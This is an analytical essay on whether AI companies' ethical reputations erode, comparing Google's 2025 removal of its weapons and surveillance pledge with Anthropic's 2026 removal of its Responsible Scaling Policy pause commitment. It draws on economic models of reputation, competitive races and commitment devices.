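# Do AI developers' ethical reputations erode over time? Google's record and Anthropic's position

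## Commitments, conduct and reputation: what could erode

On 4 February 2025, Google dropped a pledge in its AI Principles to keep its AI out of weapons and certain kinds of surveillance (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready.

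The AI Principles are the rules that Google has published for its AI work since 2018. The RSP is Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, first published in 2023. Both companies gained trust, staff and customers partly through promises like these, so the two removals raise the question of whether AI developers' ethical reputations erode over time. The question is hard to answer because people who complain that a company has lost its principles may mean any of three things, each of which can happen without the others: the company changed its promises, it now does things it used to refuse, or nobody believes it any more.

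### Words, deeds and beliefs

From here on, a commitment means a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Conduct is what the company does. Ethical reputation is what a given audience believes about the company's willingness to act rightly when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. That condition matters because a company that keeps a promise it would have kept for profit anyway gives its audience very little evidence of that willingness.

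Scholars have not agreed on a definition of corporate reputation. Olegario and McKenna (2013), in *Introduction*, an essay on the subject's history, describe Charles Fombrun's as perhaps the most widely used. Fombrun defines reputation as how attractive a particular group finds a company compared with its rivals for the same resources. By this definition, a company has several reputations, one for each group, and any of them can change because a rival got better or worse, even if the company itself did not change.

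Anthropic removed its pause commitment without changing its practice at the time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place. The protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons that it switched on in May 2025 stayed on. Anthropic weakened its promises about models it had yet to build.

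A year after deleting its pledge, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, records that Bloomberg reviewed show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google apparently still exercised some restraint without the pledge, although it took on other military work in the same months.

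A company can also keep a pledge on paper and ignore it in practice. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which a former employee accuses Google of doing this. In July 2024 a user with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud unit for help in making its Gemini model better at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. According to the complaint, staff made suggestions and ran tests while Google's public principles still ruled out weapons work. Google denies any breach and says it gave a standard help-desk answer to an account spending less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI. The allegation remains unproven. If it is true, Google's conduct departed from its principles about seven months before the published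 text changed.

A reputation can outlast both the promise and the practice it was based on. A company could delete its pledge and begin selling what it had sworn not to sell, while customers who read neither the old policy nor the new one still think of it as the careful one. Neither Google nor Anthropic is a clean example, though Anthropic comes close as far as its promises are concerned. On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, The Week's *Anthropic* (2026), a digest of press commentary, still had "the 'responsible' AI company" in its headline, though with quotation marks around "responsible" and a question mark. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to the company's brand. A lasting reputation is weak evidence of virtue, because people may keep trusting a company whose conduct has held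 up or one they have stopped watching.

Conversely, Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after the February 2026 change, while every existing safeguard was still in force.

### Who holds a reputation, and what they can do with it

Anthropic told prospective investors that it depends heavily on its customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reviewed the risk warnings in the company's prospectus, the document a firm must file before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns about its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and customers might delay purchases, drop them or demand extra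 protections in their contracts.

The harm described in that warning comes from holding to a limit. Anthropic's refusal raised its standing with some audiences but lowered it with the US government, and some customers may side with the government or want to avoid the dispute. A claim that Anthropic's reputation rose or fell therefore means little without a named audience.

Governments can pressure AI developers most forcefully, because they buy from them, regulate them, and can exclude them as suppliers. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) designated the company a supply chain risk.

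Staff can withhold their labour, which is scarce in this industry. The Washington Post recounts that employee protests in 2018 led Google not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Reputation also affects recruitment. The State of AI, drawing on a Wall Street Journal interview, describes an employee named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and found the work there sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. Staff also know things that outsiders do not, as the complaint against Google illustrates.

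Safety specialists are few and spend little money, but they have influence because they read documents that others skip, and journalists and officials rely on their judgement. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an early draft of Anthropic's rewritten RSP. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that he told TIME the change signalled a shift into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities.

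To investors, who supply capital, a reputation for safety is an asset that an accident could damage. The public can use or avoid a product and vote for politicians who promise to regulate the industry. It learns about the companies mostly from headlines, so its opinion is the slowest to respond to a change in a policy document.

### The two companies

Google, founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1998, went public in 2004 under the motto "Don't be evil". Its standing as a principled AI developer dates largely from 2018, when it gave up the drone contract and published the AI Principles, which set limits on weapons and surveillance. In *Responsible AI*, the February 2025 post that announced rewritten principles without that pledge, Google says it was among the first organisations to publish such rules and has issued a yearly transparency report since 2019. A year later, in *Our 2026 Responsible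 AI Progress Report*, Richardson and King (2026), both Google executives, still describe the company's products and research as applications of "our AI Principles". Google does not depend on this reputation for its income, though, because advertising brings in most of the income of its parent company, Alphabet, and an advertiser buying space beside search results has little reason to ask about drones.

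Anthropic is much younger and has staked more on being trusted. Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who had both worked at OpenAI, founded it in 2021 with five others, and Martin Cid Magazine describes it as identifying itself as a company that would slow down where rivals sped up. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This wording has changed since the company was founded. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 papers referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

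Anthropic gets more than 80% of its revenue from enterprise clients, and more than 1,000 of them spend over $1 million a year, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. These figures don't show whether the clients are paying for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead over its rivals largely to an early focus on business customers, an explanation that doesn't depend on ethics.

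People came to see Anthropic as principled partly because of the RSP, the first policy of its kind, which eleven other companies have since imitated. Its leaders also spoke openly about the dangers of their own product. The State of AI calls existential risk "an unusually cheap thing" for the company to have discussed, since warnings set it apart from competitors and required no sacrifice. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is harder to dismiss in that way. However, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows AI safety, concluded in a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety as it approached a stock market listing in November 2026.

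### Erosion or reasonable revision

Erosion of commitments, conduct and reputation requires different evidence in each case. A commitment has weakened if the new text forbids less than the old one, or makes a firm commitment conditional. Conduct has weakened if the company does what it once refused to do in similar circumstances, or lowers a safeguard while the danger stays the same. Showing that reputation has weakened requires a measured fall in trust within a named audience from before the event to after it, and some comparison with rivals.

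None of this yet separates decay from learning. Google wrote its pledge in 2018, before chatbots, and Anthropic wrote the first RSP in 2023, when its models did little beyond chat. Some rules written that early will be bad. Anthropic (2026) gives a fair example in its post announcing the new RSP. The old policy tied safeguards to capability thresholds and assumed that testers could tell when a model had crossed one, but in biology they could not. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are out before such trials finish. Leaving the policy unchanged after finding this out would not have been commendable.

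A change of policy looks like reasonable revision, then, to the extent that the company can answer yes to these questions:

- Did it learn something relevant that it could not have known when it made the promise?
- Did it say plainly what it was removing?
- Did it put something in place that does the same work and that outsiders can check?
- Would it have made the change even if keeping the promise had stayed cheap?

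Where the only new fact is the bill, the change is erosion.

The trouble with thresholds gives Anthropic a good answer to the question about new knowledge, but its other main reason is a weaker answer. One executive told TIME, as Semafor relates, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic had foreseen this. Williams and Freund point out that the previous version of the policy contained an escape clause in case rivals failed to match its safeguards. The company may not have expected governments to do so little in the meantime, and it says as much in its post. Google cited the spread of AI into everyday life, the arrival of common international standards and a global competition for leadership in which it wants democracies to prevail. These are real changes, but none of them is a finding about weapons or surveillance that Google lacked in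 2018.

Google did a poor job of speaking plainly about its change. Its post sets out three new tenets without mentioning the pledge they replaced. Anthropic did considerably better by spending much of its announcement on what had failed, although it never used the word "pause" there.

In place of its earlier commitments, Google now promises to judge case by case whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Outsiders have no way to check how it weighs benefits against risks. Anthropic's replacements are regular Risk Reports on its models and a published list of safety goals. Williams and Freund think both are valuable, but object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and largely decides what to redact.

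The question about cost depends on what a company would have done in circumstances that never arose, which nobody can observe. The closest substitute is the pattern over several revisions. If a company sometimes tightens its rules and sometimes loosens them, learning is a believable explanation. If it loosens them each time they are about to constrain it, its stated reasons no longer matter much. Anthropic said that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It may have been acting prudently, or it may have foreseen how hard the policy would be to keep, and one revision is not enough evidence to decide between the two.

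Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. On this view, the deletion revealed an existing weakness. Yet they also grant that the old pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation. Even a doubtful promise can constrain a company somewhat, and how much one thinks Anthropic gave up depends largely on how much one thinks the pledge constrained it.

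They add that Anthropic let people go on believing the commitment was more binding than it was. So people can have good reason to trust the next promise less, even when a revision is justified.

### The evidence and its weak points

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the question, and none is good enough alone.

- Theory can show when keeping a costly promise pays, but it usually assumes that the audience notices a breach.
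- The texts of the commitments are exact and carry dates, but they are only words.
- The companies' conduct is the most direct evidence and the most hidden: on the Pentagon's classified networks, as The Next Web notes, even Google cannot see what users ask its models to do.
- Audits hold several companies to one standard, but they rely heavily on what those companies choose to publish.
- Surveys and experiments measure reputation itself, though people's answers are a poor guide to what they will buy or where they will work.
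- Other industries offer decades of voluntary pledges to look back on, made under pressures that may not resemble those on AI developers.
- Law and corporate governance can bind a company against its will, but Anthropic's arrangements are new and have had little testing in public markets.

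## Theory: when a company keeps a promise that costs it money

Economists have mostly studied broken promises in simpler markets than AI. They ask whether a firm that promises good quality will supply it when buyers cannot check before they pay. Klein and Leffler gave the standard answer in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). In their model, no court enforces the promise, and managers do not value honesty for its own sake. Buyers talk to one another freely, so a firm that cheats one of them can never again charge anyone the high-quality price.

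Under ordinary competition, fear of exposure does not keep such a firm honest. Where rivals have pushed the price down to cost, honest sales earn nothing extra, so a firm caught cheating loses nothing of value. Buyers foresee this and won't pay for the promised quality. The firm keeps its word only if honesty earns it a continuing premium whose present value exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare that premium to "protection money" that buyers pay.

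### The reputation condition

Their model assumes that everyone notices a breach and that everyone leaves. Without those two assumptions, a company keeps its promise as long as

G < q · s · P · d/(1 − d)

Here G is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, P is the yearly premium from trust, q is the chance that the audience notices a breach, and s is the share of the premium it then withdraws. The discount factor d is what a dollar due next year is worth to the company today. The infinite sum d + d² + d³ + … equals d/(1 − d), so multiplying a yearly premium by d/(1 − d) gives its present value. In Klein and Leffler's own case, q and s both equal 1.

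If P is $100 million and d is 0.9, then d/(1 − d) is 9 and the stream of premiums is worth $900 million. With q = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the company expects a breach to cost it a fifth of that, so it keeps the promise as long as breaking it would gain less than $180 million. If s falls to 0.05 because most customers stay for the product whatever the company does, that threshold drops to $22.5 million. This is one-eighth of what it was, even though people value trust as much as before and are just as likely to notice a breach.

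For an AI company, G might be the revenue from a military contract it had promised not to take, or the value of the months it would lose by holding back a model. If the contract renews every year, G is the present value of all those years' revenue. P covers everything that trust brings in: customers who would otherwise have chosen a rival, engineers who accept lower pay, and officials who interfere less. Outsiders have no good estimate of P. The chance that a broken promise is noticed, q, is close to 1 when the change is in the text of a published policy and much lower when it happens inside a laboratory or on a classified network. The share of P lost, s, differs by audience, and experiments on how people judge hypocrisy offer some evidence about it.

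The discount factor may be unusually low in this industry. Managers who expect the next few years to settle who leads in AI will care little about the trust they would enjoy afterwards. With d = 0.5, the limit in the example drops from 180 to 20. Klein and Leffler describe the extreme case, in which everybody knows when the firm will close. The firm cheats in its last period because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this, so the firm has no reason to keep its promises in the period before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so no promise is ever credible. This reasoning fails if the end date is uncertain.

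Growth, by contrast, raises the limit because a growing company has more future business to lose. If the premium in the original example rises by 5% a year, the limit increases from 180 to about 327.

The model fits safety promises badly in one respect. Someone who buys a shoddy motor is stuck with the defect, but a customer of an AI company that has cut its safety testing may get the same AI model sooner and cheaper, while other people bear the risk. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, gives the example of software that assesses the risk posed by people awaiting trial, whose biases are more likely to harm the accused than the buyers. Customers like these have little reason to leave over a broken safety promise, so s is small for them, and punishing the company is left to staff, regulators and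 the public.

A company can also choose how to break a promise. If it breaks the promise quietly, it keeps q low. If it publishes a new policy with its reasons, q is nearly 1, and the company relies on the explanation to keep s small. Openness about a weakened commitment could therefore reflect good character, calculation, or both.

The argument so far assumes that managers care only about money. Askell and colleagues find this implausible but use it as a kind of worst case, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so. A manager who dislikes breaking promises will keep some that a purely profit-driven company would break. Only promises kept when G is above the limit are good evidence of ethics, and outsiders rarely know the limit.

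### Why reputations fade when conduct is hard to see

The condition covers a single breach. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) examines what happens to a reputation in the very long run when the audience sees conduct only through noisy signals.

Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, illustrates the problem with a firm that serves a long series of customers, each of whom buys once. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. If the customer buys the expensive product, the firm earns 2 with high effort and 3 with low effort. If the customer buys the cheap one, the firm earns 0 with high effort and 1 with low effort. In any single round, the firm therefore earns more from low effort, whatever the customer buys. Customers want the expensive product only if effort is high, so they buy the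 cheap one and the firm earns 1. Both sides would have done better with high effort and the expensive product.

Suppose customers think there is some chance that the firm is committed, meaning it always works hard, rather than ordinary, meaning it does whatever is most profitable. An ordinary firm can then gain by imitating a committed one. If it is patient enough, its expected average earnings at the outset are at least close to 2, even if customers initially thought commitment very unlikely.

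This cannot go on for ever. Cripps and colleagues proved that if the firm is in fact ordinary, customers' belief that it is committed falls to zero in the long run, with probability one, in every equilibrium of the game. The result holds under these conditions:

- Any signal can follow any conduct, so no single observation proves a breach.
- With enough observations, customers could tell one steady pattern of conduct from another.
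- Customers have one best response to the committed behaviour, and given that response, an ordinary firm would do better in a single round by behaving differently.
- The firm's kind is settled at the start and never changes.

A hypothetical restaurant shows why reputations wear away. Suppose it serves a bad meal 10% of the time when it works hard and 20% of the time when it slacks. After one bad meal, a customer who thought it equally likely to be committed to hard work or slack will put the chance of commitment at one in three, while a customer who was 99% sure of its commitment will still be 98% sure. A restaurant with an excellent name therefore loses almost none of its reputation by slacking once, so it starts to slack now and then. Over time it serves more bad meals than a committed restaurant would, and customers eventually work out which kind it is. They could go on thinking it might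 be committed only if it behaved like a committed restaurant for good, but an ordinary restaurant trusted that much would have good reason to slack.

If customers can see effort directly, the result doesn't always hold. A single lapse then exposes the firm and triggers the punishment, so fear of exposure can sustain a reputation indefinitely. Even with noisy signals, the theorem doesn't specify how long a reputation takes to fade, and it may take so long that the fading hardly affects the firm's plans at the start.

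The theorem applies to companies with a reputation for a commitment they do not have. A committed company does not lose its reputation this way, so in the model a fading reputation means the audience is learning the truth. The inference is weaker outside the model because real audiences also make mistakes and follow fashions.

The theorem applies better to AI developers' conduct than to their published commitments. Anyone can compare two versions of a policy, so outsiders can observe a deleted pledge almost perfectly. They get only noisy evidence of how long a company tests a model or how readily it accepts a doubtful result, and the theorem suggests that small lapses will occur there, each too minor to make the news. Where outsiders see nothing, as on classified networks, the theorem's second condition fails, and an undeserved reputation can survive because no evidence corrects it.

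Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation can last if something keeps renewing customers' doubt about what kind of firm they face. Two of them, Mailath and Samuelson, had already built such a model in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001). In it, firms occasionally leave the market and newcomers compete to take over their names. Inept firms can manage only low effort, while competent firms can choose how hard to work, and they work hard to set themselves apart from the inept. Because the people behind a name may have changed, customers never become so sure of it that they ignore bad results.

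The same turnover lets bad firms exploit good names. Mailath and Samuelson find that competent newcomers tend to buy average reputations and improve them, while inept ones do better by buying either a poor reputation or an excellent one, which they then deplete. Leading AI developers seldom leave the market, but their executives, owners and investors change, and a stock market listing changes the owners all at once. If the model applies to AI developers, such changes should make customers watch more closely. They may also give control of a trusted company to people who intend to exploit its reputation.

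### The race problem

A company's gain from breaking a promise also depends on what its rivals do. Askell and colleagues consider a race in which finishing first is worth more than finishing second. Safety testing, research on social effects and delayed releases take time and money that a company could use to move faster. A company that cuts back on them improves its likely place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. If they all do, they finish in roughly the same places as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous systems.

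This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Suppose two companies earn 6 each if both are careful and 2 each if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and its careless rival earns 8. Let t be the chance that the rival will be careful. A company then expects to earn 6t if it is careful and 8t + 2(1 − t), or 6t + 2, if it is careless. It therefore expects to earn 2 more by being careless, however much it trusts its rival.

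If fines or lost customers reduce the careless company's 8 to 5, being careless is worth 3t + 2, and being careful is the better choice once t exceeds two-thirds. Trust then becomes useful, as does anything that lets one company see what the other is doing. Besides trust, Askell and colleagues name four things that favour cooperation: a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse outcome when nobody is careful. They add that cooperation is usually easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because they can build trust early and retaliate later.

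Askell and colleagues present a race to the bottom on safety as a pessimistic scenario that depends on the first company to market gaining a real advantage. That advantage may be weak, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market. Drug companies also benefit from moving fast, but they don't race to the bottom on safety in the same way. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

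A promise to hold back looks weakest in such a race. If one company stops and its rivals release equally capable models on schedule, it loses customers, staff and influence while the public faces about the same danger as before. The danger may even grow if the company that stopped was the most careful. Breaking the promise might then be right, and Anthropic argued along these lines when it dropped its pause commitment.

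The argument is valid, but it assumes that rivals would soon fill the gap, and a company that profits from believing this is a poor judge of whether it is true. A company with a long lead can pause briefly and stay ahead. Rivals may also be waiting for someone else to stop first, and each of them can make the same argument about the others. The argument also doesn't explain why a company that knew it was in a race made an unconditional promise in the first place. OpenAI addressed the race directly in 2018 when, as Askell and colleagues recount, it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did.

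Outsiders can learn something about a company from a promise that only it makes, even if the promise leaves the total risk unchanged. If the company keeps its word while rivals profit from doing what it promised not to do, that is about the best evidence of its character that outsiders can get.

### The race to the top

According to a more hopeful account, competition improves safety because careful companies attract customers and staff, and their rivals copy them to keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that other companies followed within months after Anthropic published the first RSP. He also acknowledged, in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that Anthropic sometimes follows the lead of other companies.

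Economic theory partly supports the claim that safety sells. Askell and colleagues accept that when companies and buyers both know how safe a product is, buyers pay more for the safer one, so sellers invest in safety. They doubt that AI meets this condition, because buyers cannot inspect a complex model and its developers struggle to measure the risks. Customers could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a bad way to learn about irreversible failures.

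Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, makes a more formal argument. A monopolist whose customers have come to trust it can slack off, because they blame bad results on luck. Customers who can go elsewhere will leave even a firm they think well of if they think a rival is better. In the equilibrium Hörner studies, customers leave after a single disappointment, so good firms always work hard, but those that have bad luck still lose their customers and go out of business. This works only if customers experience the bad result themselves, so it works far better for unreliable software than for a small chance of catastrophe, which buyers may never observe until it happens.

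If the race to the top succeeds and rivals match the leader's safeguards, customers have less reason to pay the leader extra for them, so the premium, P, shrinks. The temptation to break the promise, G, also shrinks, because rivals now bear similar costs and keeping its word puts the leader at less of a disadvantage. The promise becomes more secure only if G falls faster than P.

The two accounts differ most clearly on what happens after one developer loosens a costly commitment. If safety sells, some of that developer's customers and staff should move to more careful rivals, which then have a reason to keep their own commitments or tighten them. If the race to the bottom is stronger, the rivals should soon loosen theirs too, and the developer that moved first should lose little. The accounts also differ on close competition. Askell and colleagues expect a leader to take more risks when a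 competitor is just behind it, whereas in Hörner's model good alternatives keep a firm working hard.

Only the race to the top predicts that rivals will copy a stricter policy when no law requires it. But such copying is hard to identify. Dubach's blog essay *Two Anthropics* points out that the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind resemble Anthropic's, but that big laboratories under similar regulatory pressure might have developed them separately. The essay also argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. That seems doubtful, because a company that loses customers to a more careful rival has more reason to copy it if the customers left because of that care.

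Rivals can also copy a policy document at little cost. Evidence that they had copied a promise that costs money, such as a promise to stop work, would be much stronger. Each account may hold for a different kind of promise, with companies matching each other on safeguards that buyers can see and cutting back on expensive ones that buyers can't see.

### Commitment devices

A company that expects to be tempted to break a promise can act in advance to make a breach less likely. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device. It can reduce the gain from a breach, make the breach more likely to be discovered, increase the penalty, or give the decision to someone who would not share in the gain.

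Contracts make it expensive to break a promise by attaching damages. They work best when there is an identifiable party with a reason to sue, which a pledge to humanity at large lacks. Even an ordinary contract can be changed if both sides agree. Klein and Leffler describe another private method, in which a firm puts up something it will lose if it cheats. In some franchises, the parent company controls the land on which the local operator builds, so an operator expelled for poor quality loses the investment. Money spent on a brand can serve the same purpose, since it is wasted if the name becomes worthless. Safety-focused branding is collateral of this kind only if customers would leave after a breach.

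Unlike a contract that binds one company, a law can bind all competitors at once, which removes much of the advantage of being careless. Law can also strengthen reputation. *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns* (2016) argues that where buyers cannot tell good products from bad, simple rules can help buyers learn which are good and give firms more reason to protect their reputations. Askell and colleagues point out that, for AI, regulators may know too little to set good rules, companies can move abroad, and liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay.

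Outside control gives the decision to people who do not profit from breaking the promise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to do this in part. How well this works depends on what those people can see, what they can veto and who can remove them. Even fully independent overseers of a single company face the race problem, because they too must ask whether stopping would make anyone safer.

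Any mechanism strong enough to stop a company from abandoning a good promise will also make it harder to correct a bad one. This is a serious drawback for rules written early in a fast-moving field. One compromise is to allow changes but require the consent of someone who gains nothing from them.

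## What Google's AI Principles said in 2018 and say now

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, after months of staff protest over the Pentagon's drone-footage contract, known as Project Maven. Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products and affect its business decisions. It also said it was willing to adapt its approach "as we learn over time". Google therefore never promised to keep the rules permanently, but it suggested that any change would come from learning something. That is a fair standard for judging the rewrite of 4 February 2025.

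### The 2018 text

The first part of the principles set out seven objectives. Google wanted its AI to benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be accountable to people, protect privacy, and meet high standards of safety and science. The seventh was to make the technology available for uses consistent with the other six. Google said it would go ahead where it believed the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides".

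The second part listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

- AI that does overall harm or probably will
- "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- tools that collect or exploit information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- anything with a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

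Google added below the list that it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would actively look for more such work. Later accounts often make the pledge broader than it was. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) describes the deleted section as a prohibition on military use, and Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) states that Google had renounced AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, but Google had ruled out neither.

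The first complaints were that the principles were vague. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) appeared the same day, and a day later The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) mocked the "wiggle room" in the wording.

Google's 2018 pledge on weapons left a lot open to interpretation. A system that shoots down incoming drones is a weapon, but its principal purpose is to destroy machines. Whether the pledge ruled out building one depends on whether the words about injury qualify "weapons" or only "other technologies", and the grammar allows both readings. The principal purpose of software that picks out vehicles in aerial video is recognition, but an officer may use the results to choose a target. Google did not explain how direct the help had to be before it counted as directly facilitating injury.

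The surveillance prohibition referred to accepted norms, but Google named no treaty or institution that sets them, and governments disagree about them. The human rights prohibition applied only to a technology's purpose, so it didn't cover a tool with a lawful purpose, however a customer later used that tool. The prohibition on overall harm allowed Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". That prohibition therefore depended largely on Google's own weighing of benefits and risks from the start.

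Even so, the list ruled out some work before anyone had estimated its benefits, which the objectives could not do. An engineer who proposed a guidance system for a missile meant to kill people could not justify the proposal by arguing that it would do more good than harm.

A later edition of Google's *AI Principles*, from before the rewrite, kept all four exclusions, left out the paragraph on military work and added that "this list may evolve". Readers would not have learned from it that Google was looking for military customers. In its progress report for 2023, Google still described the principles as its "technology ethics charter", which it had published to hold itself accountable.

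### The 2025 text

The rewritten principles come under three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together". Google's *Our AI Principles* does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance", nor does it list any work that the company refuses to do.

| 2018 exclusion | 2025 wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where benefits substantially outweigh risks | Develop and deploy AI where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" | Small: the weighing test remains |
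| Weapons, and technologies that mainly serve to injure people | None | Google may take on weapons work that passes its weighing test |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | None | Google may take on such work on the same terms |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles, among other aims | A ban on a class of technology becomes an aim of internal procedures |

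Google had already applied almost the same weighing test since 2018 to everything the exclusions did not rule out. In 2025 it moved the test from "Be socially beneficial" to "Bold innovation" and removed the exclusions.

Under the new human rights clause, Google's procedures should align with "user goals, social responsibility" and widely accepted principles of law and rights. The clause does not rank these aims, so it gives no guidance if, for example, the user is a security agency whose goals conflict with somebody's rights. In the accompanying blog post, Google made a firmer promise to focus on work that stays "consistent with" international law and human rights. Read generously, that promise covers more than the old exclusion, which concerned only a technology's purpose. But Google left it out of the principles themselves.

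Some of the objectives also became less detailed. In 2018 Google promised people opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal, and for notice and consent over the use of their data. Of these, only feedback remains in the current version, though Google has added respect for intellectual property.

In the blog post, Google also said it would take into account whether a project needs bespoke research and development or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology". It did not say how this would affect its decisions, though presumably it is more cautious about bespoke work. Under the seventh objective of 2018, Google already considered whether it was supplying general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing custom solutions. At that time, this was one of several factors in limiting harmful uses, and it applied alongside the prohibitions.

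Without them, the distinction between custom and general-purpose technology matters more, and it may not be adequate. It makes sense as a measure of involvement, since a company that designs a targeting system for an army is more deeply implicated than one whose office software the army uses. But a general-purpose model can also analyse intelligence or help to select targets. As such models improve, fewer customers will need custom systems, so a rule that requires caution only for custom work will apply to fewer and fewer cases.

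Google has not restored any of the exclusions in later versions. The Principles page of December 2025 has the same three tenets. In the foreword to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Richardson writes that the company updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", and does not mention what it removed. She adds that responsibility also means giving people broad access to AI. On its public policy site, Google objects that people have come to associate AI responsibility with avoiding risks, and describes improving people's lives as the other half of responsibility. By this definition, releasing a useful product is itself responsible, which makes it harder to show that the company has acted irresponsibly.

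### Google's reasons

James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote the February 2025 post. They begin with the spread of AI, which billions of people now use and on which countless organisations build their own products. The 2018 rule covered technology whose principal purpose was to injure people. A language model that a soldier uses to write reports does not have that purpose. The spread of AI would be a good reason to drop a rule that made Google answerable for every use of a general tool, but it is no reason to start building technology designed to injure people.

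Manyika and Hassabis then cite common standards from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies. Such standards could replace a company's own rules if they covered the same uses, but the post names none that limits weapons. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), pointed out that even the European Union's AI Act excludes military applications. The argument works better for surveillance, because the Act bans live facial recognition in public places with very narrow exceptions. The ban helps people in Europe, but Google also sells in places it doesn't cover.

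Geopolitics explains more, because if democracies are competing with hostile states for leadership in AI, refusing to build weapons for democracies has a drawback that Google may have underrated in 2018. But this argument supports allowing weapons work only for democratic governments, and Google wrote no such limit into its principles. It also doesn't support dropping the surveillance exclusion. Manyika and Hassabis want democracies to lead because they respect human rights, and a government that respects those rights shouldn't need surveillance that violates accepted norms.

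Hassabis gave Axios another reason a week later, saying that large language models had become a commodity, with Chinese, Western and open-source versions all widely available. If that is right, a refusal by Google prevents less harm than it would have in 2018. Yet he also said that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited", which is hard to reconcile with models being interchangeable. Perhaps he meant that Google's research is harder to replace than its chatbots.

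His examples of such help were defences against cyber and biological attacks that use AI. TechSpot reports that he gave the same two examples at a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026. He could have pursued both under the old principles, because Google expressly allowed cybersecurity work for armed forces in 2018 and none of the four exclusions covered biological defence.

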